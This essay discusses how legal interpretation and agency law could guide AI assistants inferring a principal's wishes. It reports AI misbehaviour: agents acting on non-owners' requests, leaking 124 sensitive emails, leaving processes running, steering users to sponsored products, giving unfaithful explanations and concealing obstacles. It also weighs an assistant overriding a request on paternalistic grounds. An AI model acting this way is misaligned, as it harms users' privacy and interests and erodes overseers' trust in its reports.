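His answer on incompleteness works better for ethics than for inference. If no law requires a hotel to be environmentally friendly, an assistant can go by the traveller's own views. But deferring to those views doesn't help when the assistant is still trying to discover them. His answer on flaws also works better for laws that bind everyone than for rules of interpretation. A developer who thinks one of these rules serves principals badly can leave it out without waiting for a court to change it.

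### Rules that do more than find out what someone wanted

Courts also protect people who relied on what someone said, make fraud harder and keep disputes cheap. Some of the rules they apply therefore override wishes that nobody doubts. Nearly every American state has a version of a 1677 English statute requiring a signed document for a sale of land. If Zehmer had agreed out loud to sell his farm and signed nothing, Lucy would probably have lost, even if both men had been serious.

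Agency law is mixed in the same way. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 conference, points out that one of the major goals of agency law is to protect the third parties an agent deals with. A principal has to accept the results of an authorised act even if he disagrees with the agent's decision.

The table sets out which rules an assistant should keep for reading its principal once those other purposes are gone.

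| Rule | Its other purpose | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words as a reasonable listener would | Protects people who relied on them | Drop it when the assistant knows what the principal meant |
| Reading doubtful terms against the drafter | Encourages clear drafting | Drop it, because a hurried traveller is not seeking an advantage |
| Ignoring earlier agreements that contradict a final document | Keeps trials short and deals certain | Drop it, because the principal's earlier messages may explain the request |
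| Requiring signatures and witnesses | Makes fraud harder and makes people stop to think | Keep a confirmation step before anything irreversible |
| Distrusting evidence from people who stand to gain | Guards against invented stories | Keep it for messages from sellers and strangers |
| Forbidding an agent to choose a reading that profits him | Deters disloyalty | Keep it, because the developer may profit |
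| Considering purpose, context and past conduct | None | Keep it |

Fraud remains a problem for assistants, though it takes a different form from a forged will. An assistant reads text from many sources and may mistake a stranger's words for its principal's. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes cases documented by Natalie Shapira and co-authors, including one in which someone obtained administrator access just by faking a display name. Probate judges have long dealt with people who claim to know what someone else wanted, and their caution seems worth copying.

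The concern about cost changes more when the doctrine is applied to AI assistants. Textualists want to avoid expensive trials over letters and conversations, but an assistant can read a thousand emails much faster than a lawyer can. The main remaining reason for it to stay close to the principal's words is privacy.

### How would a court know it was right?

A court that misreads a contract or a will rarely finds out, and an appeal shows only whether other judges agree. Federal appeal judges affirm more than 90% of trial courts' decisions, which Boeglin cites as a sign of how much lawyers agree about the law.

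Agreement among judges makes law easier to teach to a machine, but it is weak evidence that judges find out what people wanted. Appeal judges often defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, including what someone intended. Judges can also agree on a result that they know the person did not want, as the lower courts did in the Rawlings case.

Reported cases are also an unusual sample. The law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle cases whose outcomes are predictable. People also rarely sue over small sums, and they cannot sue over a misunderstanding they never notice. For example, a traveller who enjoys the weekend and never notices that the room cost $800 too much will not sue. Judges have therefore written far more about expensive disputes with uncertain outcomes than about the small choices that assistants make all day.

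Kolt and colleagues consider it a strength of law that it develops through real disputes, because each ruling makes the rules more complete. AI developers' lists of principles, by contrast, have traditionally been short, with few concrete applications. This is a good argument for studying cases when an instruction is hard to interpret. But it does not show how often legal methods interpret easy instructions correctly, and a model that learned mainly from litigation might overestimate how often the meaning of people's words is in doubt.

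Accuracy has been modest in studies that could check the answers. Relatives were right about patients' choices 68% of the time, and lawyers and judges were right about hidden contract clauses about 59% of the time. But neither experiment really tested a legal method. The relatives did not have to rank their evidence as the New Jersey courts would, and the lawyers heard no witnesses or arguments. A fair test would give two groups the same evidence about a person, teach only one group the doctrine, and compare both groups' answers with what the person wanted. The closest attempt, He and colleagues' work with canons of construction, measured whether AI models agreed with one another, not whether they were right.

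Law may deserve more credit for the way it deals with doubt. Missouri's demand for strong proof, an agent's duty to ask and a principal's freedom to reject an unauthorised purchase all limit the damage from a wrong guess. These rules could therefore help an assistant even if judges are no better than anyone else at guessing what a person wanted.

### Without a courtroom or a licence to lose

When Judge Friendly had to decide what "chicken" meant in a contract, the buyer and seller each produced evidence and attacked the other's. Friendly explained his decision in writing, and the loser could appeal. An assistant choosing a hotel has to interpret the user's request without anyone arguing for the cheaper room.

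Boeglin thinks assistants can manage without such procedures because they would use law to guide their own conduct, not to make rulings that bind other people. This is convincing for a room the traveller can cancel, because he can overrule the assistant himself and knows better than any appeal judge what he wanted. It is less convincing for a purchase that nobody can undo. A developer could have a second model argue for the other hotel, but Arbel and Hoffman found that different models tend to make mistakes on the same contracts, so the second model might miss whatever the first one missed.

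Written reasons are also hard to reproduce in AI systems. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring these systems to justify their decisions, as the law requires of many officials, but warn that current methods of explaining a model's output are often unreliable. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and co-authors in which models gave plausible explanations that left out a real influence on their answers, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples. A judge's opinion may also leave out the real reason, but the losing side has a lawyer looking for weaknesses in the opinion.

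Human agents do their work outside court, but they risk being taken to court over it. Cheong and colleagues argue that this risk is one of several things missing from AI assistance, and that agency law therefore cannot be applied to it unchanged.

The first objection is that agency law deals in pairs of one principal and one agent, whereas several parties shape an AI assistant at once. Even in a large organisation, the law treats each link in the chain as a pair. With an assistant, one company may train the model, another host it and a third add instructions and tools, all before the user types anything. The user has no contract with most of these companies and cannot see their instructions. In the authors' view, none of the companies alone fits the legal role of agent.

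The companies' aims may also differ from the user's. Cheong and colleagues report that when Addison Wu and co-authors tested 23 models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The models left out facts and framed the options selectively, without lying outright. Complete loyalty to the user would not be a safe remedy, because an assistant that ignored its developer's safety rules might help its user commit a crime.

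Accountability also fails, partly because software has nothing to lose. If an assistant does harm, the injured person may also be unable to prove whether the trainer, the host or the developer was at fault. Employers normally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But courts decide what counts as part of the work partly by asking whether the employee had personal motives, which makes little sense for software. Cheong and colleagues argue that without accountability, a duty becomes a "design specification" that someone has to write in advance, rather than a standard for judging an agent's conduct.

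### Duties as design guidance

Boeglin could accept most of that description. He argues that an AI system can learn from fiduciary duties and try to uphold them, even if it should never be a legal fiduciary. Kolt and colleagues add that borrowing legal concepts does not require giving AI systems legal rights and does not replace holding companies liable. On this view, a design specification is what developers should hope to get from law. OpenAI's coding assistant concealed fewer obstacles after its instructions were changed, even though the model could not be sued.

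The lack of a single principal is also less of a problem for inferring what a person wants than for being loyal to him. Whether the traveller wants to be near the track does not depend on who trained the model, and the rules for weighing his messages and past bookings still make sense. But one of the companies could bias the weighing in a way he cannot see. Human professionals also have divided obligations, and Kolt and colleagues give the example of a lawyer's duties to her client, her firm and the legal system. But a client can find out what those duties are.

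Guidance is weak because a company can change or ignore it. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers can use their terms of service to narrow the duties they owe, and that most fields in which assistants work have no equivalent of the special rules for lawyers and financial advisers. Cheong and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to consider dividing duties among the companies involved, as American law does for investment advisers, brokers and custodians. They also want records showing which company's instructions shaped a decision. Until then, they want developers to tell users plainly that an assistant is not a fiduciary. A developer could do that and still train the assistant to behave loyally.

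### Knowing a rule and following it

Current models know a great deal of law, though their readings of disputed words can still change with the phrasing of a question. A less familiar difficulty, raised by Boeglin, is that an assistant has to recognise the situation it is in, whereas legal tests for AI usually describe the situation and ask for the legal result. When booking a hotel, for example, the assistant has to notice that the price has made the request ambiguous, or that its developer earns a commission on one of the rooms.

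A model can also know the right thing to do and not do it. In one of Shapira's cases, an assistant recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out someone else's request involving the owner's files, then carried it out anyway. Another correctly described the risks of leaving programs running indefinitely but did nothing about the ones it had started. These cases date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may behave better. But higher scores on legal exams would not show that they do, because the problem was in how the assistants acted.

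### Preferences or the norms of a role?

The argument for borrowing from law assumes that an assistant should find out what its principal wants and, within limits, do it. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026), most widely used AI systems rest on a related assumption, that a system which follows people's preferences will also follow their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, rejects that assumption. People's preferences change, and they may adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Some options are so different that a person has no settled preference between them, and some preferences are to harm others.

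Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want a general assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant, which they describe roughly as follows:

- It does not claim to be certain what the person wants, or assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better.
- It respects the person's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and does not manipulate them.
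- It respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

Preferences then become evidence about how to assist someone well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already treat preferences this way, even if they don't describe it like that. When people rate whether a response is helpful or harmless, they apply a standard for good responses rather than report what they want for themselves.

Agency law largely follows role norms. An agent must disclose a conflict of interest even if her principal has never thought about the subject, because disclosure is part of being an agent. The duties to ask and to pass on important facts also resemble Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' first two standards. England's best-interests test is even closer, since a patient's wishes are important evidence under it but do not settle the decision. Substituted judgment is the furthest away, because it aims only to reproduce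 one person's choice.

The biggest difference concerns immediate requests, since agency law gives priority to the principal's latest instruction. Suppose a traveller who has resolved to save money asks for the $1,000 room. If the assistant refused to book it because thrift was his deeper value, it would treat a capable adult as if he had lost capacity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues probably wouldn't want that either, since they emphasise autonomy, but they don't explain how much priority a person's values should have.

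Role norms also leave an assistant with much to infer about what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and list travel planning among the narrow tasks where people can usually weigh cost against quality. A good assistant would know to ask about the room, but if the traveller cannot reply, it still needs evidence about his preferences.

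There is also no agreed standard for a good AI assistant. Cheong and colleagues point out that courts can recognise a careless broker or surgeon because licensing exams, professional codes and malpractice cases have built up a shared idea of competence. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide the standards collectively, but for now developers largely write their own.

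### What better evidence costs

To find a race ticket in the traveller's inbox, an assistant needs access to the inbox, which may also hold medical results, bank statements and messages from friends who never agreed to let software read them. In another of Shapira's cases, assistants disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank account details and medical records after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. Cheong and colleagues also warn that a provider could collect what users tell an assistant and use it to train other models.

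Agency law deals with only part of this problem. It forbids an agent to misuse a principal's confidential information, but it does not settle how much of that information the agent may look through, perhaps because no human agent would read ten years of correspondence before booking a hotel. In a lawsuit, a judge can limit what each side must hand over, and the search normally ends with the case, but an AI assistant may keep its access for years.

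An assistant often needs much less. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two past choices predicted new ones as well as a person's written instructions did. The assistant could check the traveller's calendar for 30 May before opening any email, and stop once it finds the race. If he can answer, asking him is usually better still, because his reply reveals nothing else about him.

The case for a wide search is strongest when the principal cannot answer and a mistake would be serious, as with an unconscious patient. But a principal who cannot answer also cannot object to what his family or a hospital might learn from the search. A principal can reduce this risk beforehand by choosing which accounts the assistant may open if it cannot reach him, and who may see what it finds.
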